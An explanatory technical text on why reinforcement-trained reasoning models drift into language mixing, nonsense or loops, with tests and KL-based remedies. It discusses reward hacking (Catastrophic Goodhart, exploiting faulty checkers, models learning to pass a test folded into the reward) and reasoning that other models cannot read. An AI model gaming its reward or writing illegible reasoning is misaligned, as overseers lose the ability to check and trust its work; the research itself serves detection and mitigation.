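### Language mixing and other unreadable reasoning

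A training collapse lowers accuracy, so the developer notices it, but reasoning can also become hard to read while accuracy keeps rising. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to follow and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one response. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this mixing to the base model's training on several languages, especially English and Chinese, and notes that it was worse when the training prompts were in several languages.

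For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It then added a language consistency reward during reinforcement learning, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that belong to the target language. A response with 10% of its words in another language loses 0.1, compared with 1 for a wrong answer. But GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all 16 responses in a group are correct and properly formatted, their rewards differ only in language consistency, and the division makes the resulting advantages about as large as those from differences in correctness.

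DeepSeek tested the effect of the extra reward on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The model's language became steadily less consistent during training without the reward but stayed consistent with it. Adding the reward left mathematics scores about the same and lowered programming scores slightly, so mixing languages gave this model little or no advantage in mathematics and perhaps a small one in programming. The reward also addresses only one kind of unreadable reasoning, because a paragraph made entirely of English words can still be meaningless.

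*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that researchers don't agree on how to measure readability. Some test whether a weaker model can use the reasoning to detect bad responses. Others ask people or an AI judge whether they can follow it, and still others look for meaningless passages. These tests can give different results. The paper notes that reasoning can be coherent from one sentence to the next but skip a step that only a strong model could fill in.

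Sullivan and Koller test whether a model's reasoning contains usable information. They cut it off before the answer, hide the problem and ask other models to predict the answer. In a separate test of self-legibility, they ask for the same prediction using a prompt with worked examples about muffins and ticket prices. Comparing how well a model reads its own reasoning with how well other models read it could help distinguish private shorthand from noise. If only the model that wrote the reasoning can predict the answer, the reasoning contains information that other models can't extract.

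Outcome training also doesn't ensure that a model uses its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measures how much the predicted answer changes when the reasoning is cut short, and whether an external verifier can recover the answer from the reasoning. RLVR did not generally improve either measure. On some tasks, cutting the reasoning short barely changed the model's answers. The paper's explanation is that models can solve many of the tasks without written reasoning, so training can raise accuracy without shaping what they write. If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, changes in the reasoning's wording can't affect the reward.

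Informal experiments with small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 suggest which settings produce strange text. Training at a sampling temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for entropy, filled solutions to school arithmetic problems with unrelated words while accuracy held steady or rose. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, the models produced little or no strange text. A negative KL penalty, which rewards the model for moving away from the reference model, often produced long strings of repeated characters after a correct solution. In both cases, the steps that led to the answer remained readable. Length penalties shortened the reasoning, and tight limits made it useless, but they did not produce text that was both unreadable and effective. These settings are unusual and the models are small, so the results show some ways strange text can arise but do not explain why larger models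 write it.

### Explanations for the drift

The simplest explanation is that the reward depends only on the final answer, not on the wording. This explains why training doesn't remove strange text that leaves the answer unchanged, but not where that text comes from, since the reward doesn't push the wording in any particular direction.

Chance could raise the probability of some rare tokens, because they appear in too few responses for luck to average out. Suppose half the responses in a batch have a positive advantage, and 1,000 unusual tokens that have no effect on correctness each appear in five responses. About 31 of these tokens will appear only in responses with a positive advantage, so the update will raise their probability. It will lower the probability of about 31 others, which appear only in responses with a negative advantage. As a token becomes more common, luck averages out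 and the accidental push fades, but the outcome reward doesn't reverse the earlier increase.

Loose clipping would allow more such accidents. In the first reinforcement-learning stage for R1, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter to 10, which lets a ratio rise to 11 before the gradient stops. A token with a probability of 0.001 could then reach 0.011 within one batch, compared with 0.0012 under the common limit of 1.2. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that lower values cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while higher values risked instability. The effect of temperature in the informal experiments also fits this explanation, since a higher temperature makes the program sample more rare tokens. But the same odd words appeared in runs with different random seeds, which chance alone wouldn't produce, so something in the starting model must have made those words more likely.

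A more worrying possibility is that the strange text is a useful compression that fits more reasoning into each token than ordinary language does. If so, replacing it with plain text of the same length should lower accuracy. Training should also put some pressure on the model to be brief, but R1-Zero had no length penalty and its responses grew longer throughout training. The experiments with length limits didn't produce a working shorthand either.

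Another test is the entropy of token frequencies, which measures how evenly a text uses the vocabulary, regardless of order. A compressed language should use its tokens more evenly and so have higher entropy. In an informal comparison of two versions of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the reasoning of the version trained with reinforcement learning instead had about 0.5 nats less entropy per token than that of the instruction-tuned version. For scale, entropy falls from 1.39 to 0.94 nats per word when a text goes from using four words equally often to using one of them 70% of the time and the others 10% each.

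This counts against compression as a general effect of the training, but only weakly. Answers written for users contain varied adjectives and polite phrases, and training may remove these before it compresses anything. A comparison of two finished models can't show whether this happened. The average could also hide a few dense passages in otherwise repetitive text. Because the measure ignores the order of tokens, it gives only an upper limit on the information per token. For example, a text that alternates between two words has a measured entropy of 0.69 nats, although each word is predictable from the one before.

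The remaining explanation is that the strange styles were already in the training data. Web text includes private notes, chat logs, bilingual conversations and badly translated pages. If a model answers correctly more often when it writes in one of these registers, outcome training will favour that register. DeepSeek explains language mixing this way. The same explanation probably applies to R1-Zero's use of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", which became five to seven times more frequent during training. The word "wait" was almost absent at first and became much more frequent after step 8,000. People often say it when they think aloud but seldom write it in a finished proof. Confidence rewards made such words rarer, so the increase isn't a general effect of reinforcement learning.

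Existing registers would also explain why the same odd words turn up in separate runs, since all the runs start from the same model. A developer could test this explanation directly by searching the training data for similar passages, or by measuring the probability the base model assigns to an odd word when it first occurs.

Of these explanations, existing registers best explain language mixing and conversational reasoning, and chance combined with indifference plausibly explains isolated nonsense. Compression has the weakest evidence. The causes could also combine. A word may spread by accident and later acquire a use, and a sample of reasoning from a single point in training wouldn't show which came first.

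### Text that is both probable and strange

Responses from Karan and Du's GRPO model were among the most probable under its base model, which seems hard to reconcile with reports that outcome training leads to nonsense. The two findings are partly compatible because an average over a whole response can hide a few very improbable tokens. Suppose a 1,000-token solution averages 0.3 nats per token, or 300 nats in total. Inserting ten nonsense words at 12 nats each adds 120 nats but raises the average only to 0.42. The response would still be much more probable per token than ordinary human text, which averages 2 nats or more, although a reader would notice the nonsense at once.

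Repetition makes strange words even harder to detect from average surprisal, because the base model assigns a higher probability to each repeat. If a passage consists of one word 50 times, and the first occurrence has a surprisal of 12 nats while the others average 0.1, the passage averages 0.34 nats per token.

The two observations also come from different training runs. Karan and Du's comparison used a model tuned on the MATH problems. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with a KL penalty of weight 0.001. DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how far the model moved from a recent version, not from the original base model. Many small changes could therefore add up without the penalty becoming large.

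## Checking whether outputs have left human text, and holding them near it

A response's average surprisal can hide nonsense, so a check for departure from human text has to look at short stretches and compare them with human writing of the same kind. If the check finds a problem, a developer can try to keep the model near human text during training or generation. The usual method is a KL penalty, which allows much larger departures than most people expect.

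### A surprisal test in short windows

The test has six steps:

1. Collect a few hundred human texts of the same kind as the outputs. For solutions to competition problems, use solutions that people wrote, because news articles have a different surprisal.
2. Choose a base model as the scorer and keep it fixed.
3. Generate outputs with the sampling settings that users will get.
4. Give the scorer each text after the same prompt, and record the surprisal of every token given its prefix.
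5. Average the surprisal within windows of, say, 50 tokens.
6. Set a lower and an upper limit that few human windows cross. Then compare how often the outputs cross them with how often a second set of human texts does.

Windows below the lower limit usually contain loops or stock phrasing, and windows above the upper limit usually contain gibberish.

The scorer should be a base model because further training changes what a model's probabilities mean. *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (Wagner and Abend, 2025) distinguishes estimating how often people write something from predicting the best response. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and people report the results faithfully. A model of their text should give "heads" a probability of 0.6, but a model rewarded for correct guesses should always answer "heads", which gives every human report of tails a probability near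 zero. Wagner and Abend argue that phrasing the prompt as a question has a similar effect even on a base model, which is why human texts and outputs need the same prompt.

As an illustration, suppose human windows average 2.4 nats per token with a standard deviation of 0.3, and set the limits three standard deviations away, at 1.5 and 3.3. A 500-token response contains a loop and a burst of nonsense:

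| Part of the response | Windows | Nats per token | Standard deviations from the human mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 7 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Loop | 2 | 0.1 | −7.7 |
| Nonsense | 1 | 7.0 | +15.3 |
| Whole response | 10 | 2.4 | 0 |

The whole response has exactly the human average because the loop and the nonsense cancel, but three of its ten windows are far outside the limits.

Some windows of human text will cross the limits too. If the windows were independent and normally distributed, 0.27% would. A 500-token human text would then have a 2.7% chance of at least one false alarm, and a 5,000-token text a 24% chance. Because longer texts are more likely to contain a false alarm, comparing the share of windows outside the limits is fairer than counting the responses with at least one such window. Real surprisals are skewed, so percentiles of the human windows make better limits than standard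 deviations.

The developer should also compare the two sets of windows as a whole. If the outputs average 1.8 nats and hardly ever fall below 1.5, few windows will be flagged, but the model has still moved towards stock phrasing. Testing the model before training also matters, because plain samples from GPT-2 already had higher surprisal than human text.

Averaging over a 50-token window can miss a single odd word, because a word at 12 nats raises the average by only 0.19. High and low values can also cancel within a window, since ten tokens of gibberish at 11.6 nats and 40 tokens of looping text at 0.1 average 2.4. Counting the tokens above 10 nats and below 0.1 nats in each window catches both cases. The test should not be part of the reward, because a model trained to pass it could learn to mix nonsense and stock phrases in the right proportions.

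### Tests that don't use a base model's probabilities

Counting repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, is the simplest way to find loops. Cundy and Ermon use

rep-n = 100 × (1 − number of distinct n-grams / total number of n-grams).

A 100-token text that repeats a phrase of five different tokens 20 times has 99 pairs of adjacent tokens but only five distinct pairs, so its rep-2, the percentage of pairs that repeat an earlier one, is 95. Random words score close to zero, so a low score doesn't rule out gibberish. Rep-2 also rises with length, even in good writing, so compared texts should be the same length.

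In human text, the frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/kˢ, with s close to 1 (Zipf's law). The number of distinct words grows as a power of the text's length, with an exponent below 1 (Heaps' law). With an exponent of 0.5, for example, a text four times as long has twice as many distinct words. Text stuck in a loop adds no new words, while random draws from a large vocabulary keep adding them.

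Meister and Cotterell (2021), in *Language Model Evaluation Beyond Perplexity*, compared a million human texts from Wikipedia with a million texts from each of several models and sampling methods. They measured the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 (identical) to 1. Human text was 0.148 away from the Zipf curve fitted to it. The text closest to a Zipf curve came from a model that predicts each word from the previous two, combined with a form of beam search, and it was the worst text of all. Developers should therefore compare outputs with real human word counts instead of with Zipf's law. Even that comparison ignores word order, so an essay with its words shuffled would still pass. With a million samples, almost any difference is statistically significant, so the size of the difference matters more.

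MAUVE compares two collections of texts by their meaning and style as well as their word counts. It uses a neural network to convert each text into a list of numbers, reduces these lists to a few dimensions, and combines forward and reverse KL between the two collections into a score from 0 to 1, where higher means more similar. Because the score describes a whole collection, it can't identify individual bad responses, and rare failures barely change it. If 1% of outputs were loops and the rest were perfect, the forward KL would rise by only 0.01 nats. The score also depends on the set-up. Cundy and Ermon measured 0.51 for plainly trained GPT-2 small, while Finlayson and colleagues got at least 0.85 for the same size of model with truncated sampling and different prompts.

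Readers can notice text that is fluent but makes no sense, although researchers disagree about how to measure legibility. A reader who sees one response at a time can't judge how much the responses vary. In a comparison by Finlayson and colleagues, raters preferred the less varied of two settings by 50% to 42%, probably for this reason.

Tests on single texts can't detect a model that answers every request for a poem with the same good poem, because each copy passes. Measuring diversity across samples can reveal this problem, for example by drawing 16 responses to each prompt and counting how many differ in substance. Gibberish also scores very well on this measure, so it is useful only alongside the tests on single texts.

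### Where the scorer misjudges text

Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, which makes it hard to check a base model's estimates. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by building an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated its samples as the language, so they could compute every sentence's true probability. They then trained new models on a million of these samples and used those models to score 500,000 others.

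The new models gave the sentences too little probability on average. Any imperfect model does this, because the average gap in log-probability is the forward KL, which can't be negative. The gap was larger for rarer sentences, which is more informative. The models also gave too much probability to sentences that LeBrun and colleagues had deliberately corrupted. More training data reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it. In the window test, these errors make unusual human writing and gibberish harder to tell apart.

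Ranga, Bedampeta and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Any Good at Density Modeling?*, used an even simpler language, the numbers from zero to two million written in words. A 6-million-parameter model trained on samples from it made grammatical mistakes less than 1% of the time. It learned probabilities that rose and fell with the last digit, which the final word reveals. It failed to learn probabilities that depended on whether the number was divisible by 3, because the wording gives no simple clue. It also gave too much probability to numbers such as "one", which often occur inside longer numbers. A model this small is weak evidence about large ones, but if they make the same error, the window test will be too lenient towards common phrases that appear where people wouldn't use them.

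Recent text collections contain a lot of machine-written text. A base model trained on them may give low surprisal to phrases that chatbots use much more often than people do, and the human sample may include chatbot output too. Texts from before late 2022 are safer for the sample. Using an older base model for scoring also helps, but it will overstate the surprisal of new names and terms.

Finally, a correct proof may be unlike anything in the sample. If it introduces new notation, surprisal should fall as the notation is repeated, whereas a stream of new nonsense words stays surprising. Repeated nonsense also becomes predictable, so someone still has to check whether the flagged passages are correct.

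### What a KL penalty allows

With a KL penalty, training maximises the average reward minus β times the reverse KL from the model π to a reference model p:

Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / p(y) )

Nicolicioiu and colleagues derive the optimum by adding a multiplier λ for the condition that the probabilities add up to one. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β ( ln( π(y) / p(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

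Solving for π(y) and collecting the constants in Z gives the formula used in earlier sections:

π*(y) = p(y) exp( R(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ p(y) exp( R(y)/β ).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this formula to the Boltzmann distribution in physics and to work on control theory from the 2000s. Substituting it back, as *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) does, shows that the quantity being maximised equals

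β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Since Z doesn't depend on π, training with the penalty is the same as minimising reverse KL to π*.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a token-by-token form of the optimum. For each next token, the optimum multiplies the reference probability by the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's possible continuations after that token. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and β is 0.1. If the reference model would finish correctly 50% of the time after one token and 1% of the time after another, the optimum multiplies the odds of the first against the second by about 50. The penalised optimum therefore takes into account what may follow each token, as sequence sharpening does.

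The reference model p gives every possible string a positive probability. With finite rewards, π* does too, so requiring it to stay within p's strict support excludes nothing. The change in relative odds matters much more. If one response has a reward 1 higher than another, its odds relative to the other are e^(1/β) times as high under π* as under p. This factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, at β = 0.1, and e¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³⁴, at β = 0.001. At β = 0.001, the higher-reward response can have a log-probability 1,000 nats lower under p and still be as probable as the other under π*. A hundred tokens of gibberish at 10 nats each have a total surprisal of 1,000 nats.

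Responses with the same reward keep their relative odds at any β, as with checked answers, so strange text gains only if it raises the reward. But a small flaw in the reward is enough. If a reward model scores some odd phrase 0.05 too high, the odds of responses containing it rise by a factor of e⁵⁰ at β = 0.001, which is enough to offset four tokens with a surprisal of 12 nats each.

Real networks can't represent π* exactly, and this makes a small β riskier. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training then tends towards models that write a few valid outputs over and over. Suppose one available model is right 95% of the time and has a KL of 3 nats from the reference. Another always writes the same correct response, which has a surprisal of 40 nats under the reference, so that model's KL is also 40 nats. At β = 0.01 the first scores 0.92 and the second 0.60. At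 β = 0.001 they score 0.947 and 0.960, so the repetitive model scores higher. The paper presents this collapse as a qualitative prediction. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes collapse to the objective of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty only opposes. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the model's current probability of that outcome, so that common outcomes lose their advantage.

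### Penalties with the wrong gradient

The formula for π* assumes that the training program follows the correct gradient, and many programs don't. For each sampled token, let d be its log-probability under the model minus its log-probability under the reference. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) studies two common estimates of the KL, d and e^(−d) − 1 + d. Both are correct on average, and the second is usually less noisy. A program can subtract either estimate from the reward, or add it to the loss and differentiate it with the sampled tokens held fixed.

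| Estimate | Subtracted from the reward | Differentiated in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| d | Right gradient on average, stable training | Zero gradient on average, unstable training |
| e^(−d) − 1 + d | Biased gradient, training collapsed | Biased gradient, stable training |

Differentiating d gives the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability, which averages to zero. The program therefore adds noise to the updates but no penalty, whatever β is. When Shah and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems this way, training was unstable at every β they tried except 0.1.

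A plausible explanation for the collapse with the second estimate in the reward is that it penalises the model for choosing tokens that are more probable under the reference. Suppose the model draws a token that is ten times as probable under the reference as under the model. Then d is −2.3, so subtracting it from the reward adds a bonus of 2.3, which moves the model back towards the reference. The second estimate is 10 − 1 − 2.3 = 6.7, so subtracting it lowers the reward by 6.7. This makes the token even rarer, and the penalty is larger the next time the model draws it.

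GRPO usually puts the second estimate in the loss. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* shows that this gives the gradient of forward KL at each prefix, so training heads for a different optimum. For a one-token response, the new optimum is

π(y) = β p(y) / (λ − R(y)),

where λ makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference gives a right and a wrong answer 0.5 each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. At β = 0.1, the reverse-KL optimum prefers the right answer by 22,000 to 1, and the forward-KL optimum by only 20 to 1. At β = 0.001, the ratios are e¹⁰⁰⁰ and about 2,000. Forward KL keeps far more of what the reference would write, including its mistakes. For longer responses, the prefixes still come from the model being trained, so the method doesn't minimise forward KL over whole responses either.

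These differences had little effect while the model stayed close to its reference. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* reports that the usual GRPO penalty and the correct one gave similar rewards for the same KL when training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β = 0.001. In distillation from a 70-billion-parameter teacher, where the two models start far apart, the GRPO version barely reduced reverse KL. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and gradients that also counted later disagreement reduced it faster. The distillation comparison measures reduction in divergence, not accuracy.

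Shah and colleagues report that the correct penalty gave better models than the biased versions, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. A developer who relies on the penalty should subtract d from the reward and check that the measured KL falls when β is large.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Even a correctly computed penalty can fail if the reward has large errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as true value plus error and study what a small KL divergence guarantees. The guarantee depends on how often the reference model's outputs have extreme errors. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

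Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t². It then exceeds 1,000 for one in a million of the reference's outputs. A model that writes such outputs one time in a thousand, and otherwise behaves like the reference, raises its average reward by about 2, with a KL from the reference of 0.006 nats. If it instead writes outputs whose error exceeds a million, one time in a million, the gain is again about 2, and the KL is 0.000013 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small KL from the reference. If only the error is heavy-tailed, the true value of these models' outputs may be no better than the reference's. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

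With light tails, the average reward can't rise much unless the KL does. If the error is also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, lowering β makes the optimum's true value grow without limit. A bounded reward also prevents the catastrophe. For rewards between 0 and 1, such as those for checked answers, the average can't rise by more than √(KL/2), which is 0.055 for a KL of 0.006 nats. A model can still exploit a faulty checker, but it can't do so often without a larger KL.

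To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested open reward models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards for random token sequences and for chatbot responses were mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Writing the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL and raise the average reward by less than 0.03, so exploiting it wouldn't be worthwhile. Newer reward models may behave differently, and errors in real rewards probably aren't independent of quality.

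The theorem shows that a bad model with low KL exists, though training may not produce it. It also shows why averages are poor at detecting such a model. A model that writes something extreme once in a thousand responses will have nearly normal average surprisal, KL and MAUVE. The developer should therefore read the responses with the highest rewards and those with the most unusual windows.

### Mixing in human text

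A KL penalty holds the model near another model. To hold it near human text directly, a developer can mix batches of human text into training and add the ordinary loss on them, with a weight w. This is a forward-KL penalty towards human text, so it directly limits drift as Sullivan and Koller define it. For whole responses, the optimum has the same form as above, with the human probability h in place of the reference:

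π(y) = w h(y) / (λ − R(y))

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, λ is at most 1 + w, so every human text keeps at least w/(1 + w) of its human probability. With w = 0.1, that fraction is one eleventh, so the surprisal of the whole text rises by at most 2.4 nats.

This guarantee protects human text but doesn't rule out anything else. Suppose only strings that nobody writes earn a reward of 1, and all human texts earn 0. With w = 0.1, the optimal model writes human text 10% of the time and the rewarded strings 90% of the time. The formula then applies only to the human texts, with λ = 1. The same weakness appears at the token level. If a model gives 1% of its probability to nonsense at every step, its loss on human text rises by only 0.01 nats per token, but a 1,000-token response is almost certain to contain some nonsense.

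The human texts also need to resemble the task. A large network can predict web pages well and still write strangely after a mathematics prompt, so the mixture should include human solutions in the model's format. Training on these texts takes only a modest amount of extra computation, because the program doesn't have to generate anything.

### Deleting a mistake

Training only on human text never exposes the model to its own mistakes. *SequenceMatch* adds a backspace action that deletes the last token. During training, Cundy and Ermon insert random tokens into human text with probability 0.001 per position and teach the model to delete them. They also generate text from the model and minimise a divergence between human text and an equal mixture of human and generated text.

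In the earlier example of compounding errors, only 37% of 1,000-token outputs stayed human-like. If the model deleted nine tenths of its wrong tokens straight away, the figure would rise to 90%.

Cundy and Ermon fine-tuned GPT-2 small on web text in three ways. Their diversity score combines rep-2, rep-3 and rep-4, and higher values mean less repetition. The surprisal figures are the logarithms of the perplexities they report.

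| Training | MAUVE | Surprisal per token | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.51 | 1.51 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary loss, with backspace | 0.55 | 1.51 | 0.44 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.97 | 1.55 | 0.58 |

SequenceMatch predicted human text slightly worse, by 0.04 nats per token, but generated text that resembled it much more closely. Adding the backspace alone gave little benefit, so most of the gain depended on the new loss. Each result comes from a single run, and GPT-2 is a model from 2019. The main drawback is that the method generates text during training, which is much slower than computing a loss on existing text. Cundy and Ermon reduce the slowdown by reusing samples from earlier steps. Deleting a token at generation time takes almost no extra computation.

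### Cutting off unlikely tokens

Truncated sampling discards low-probability tokens during generation, without changing the network. Finlayson and colleagues prove that if the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ, discarding every token with a probability of 1 − e^(−δ) or less leaves only tokens that can occur in real text. When a token is impossible, the true probabilities of the other tokens sum to 1, so the model must give them at least e^(−δ) in total. At most 1 − e^(−δ) remains for the impossible token.

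For δ = 0.1, the guarantee requires a threshold of 9.5%, which removes every token with a surprisal above 2.35 nats. Human text in the window example averages 2.4 nats, so this cut-off would remove much of what people write. Nobody can measure δ for natural language, and the errors that LeBrun and colleagues found suggest that it is large for rare text. The thresholds used in practice are much lower and have no proven guarantee.

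A single threshold also can't keep a good token while discarding a more probable bad one. Finlayson and colleagues avoid this problem using a known limitation of the network. GPT-2 computes the scores for about 50,000 tokens from only 768 to 1,600 numbers, so it can produce only some of the possible distributions. For each doubtful token, their program checks whether any distribution that gives it zero probability could have led a well-trained network to the same output. If none could, the token must be possible, so the program keeps it. In their three-token example, this rule rejects a token with a probability of 0.33 and keeps one with 0.17.

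The full check takes over a minute per token. A simplified version takes about a second, and because the program can accept probable tokens without running it, the average is about 0.1 seconds per token, or 100 seconds for a 1,000-token response. With strict truncation, the simplified version raised MAUVE by 2 to 3 points out of 100 for all four sizes of GPT-2. Human raters preferred it only slightly, by 48% to 47% in one comparison and 43% to 38% in another. When each method used its best settings, neither was consistently better.

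Truncation can also keep strange prefixes out of training, as in the top-p sampling used for distillation. But it only removes improbable tokens. Every token in a repetition loop is highly probable, so truncation doesn't remove loops at any threshold, and stricter truncation makes sampling more like greedy decoding, which produced the most loops in GPT-2. Truncated samples therefore still need to be checked against the lower limit of the window test.
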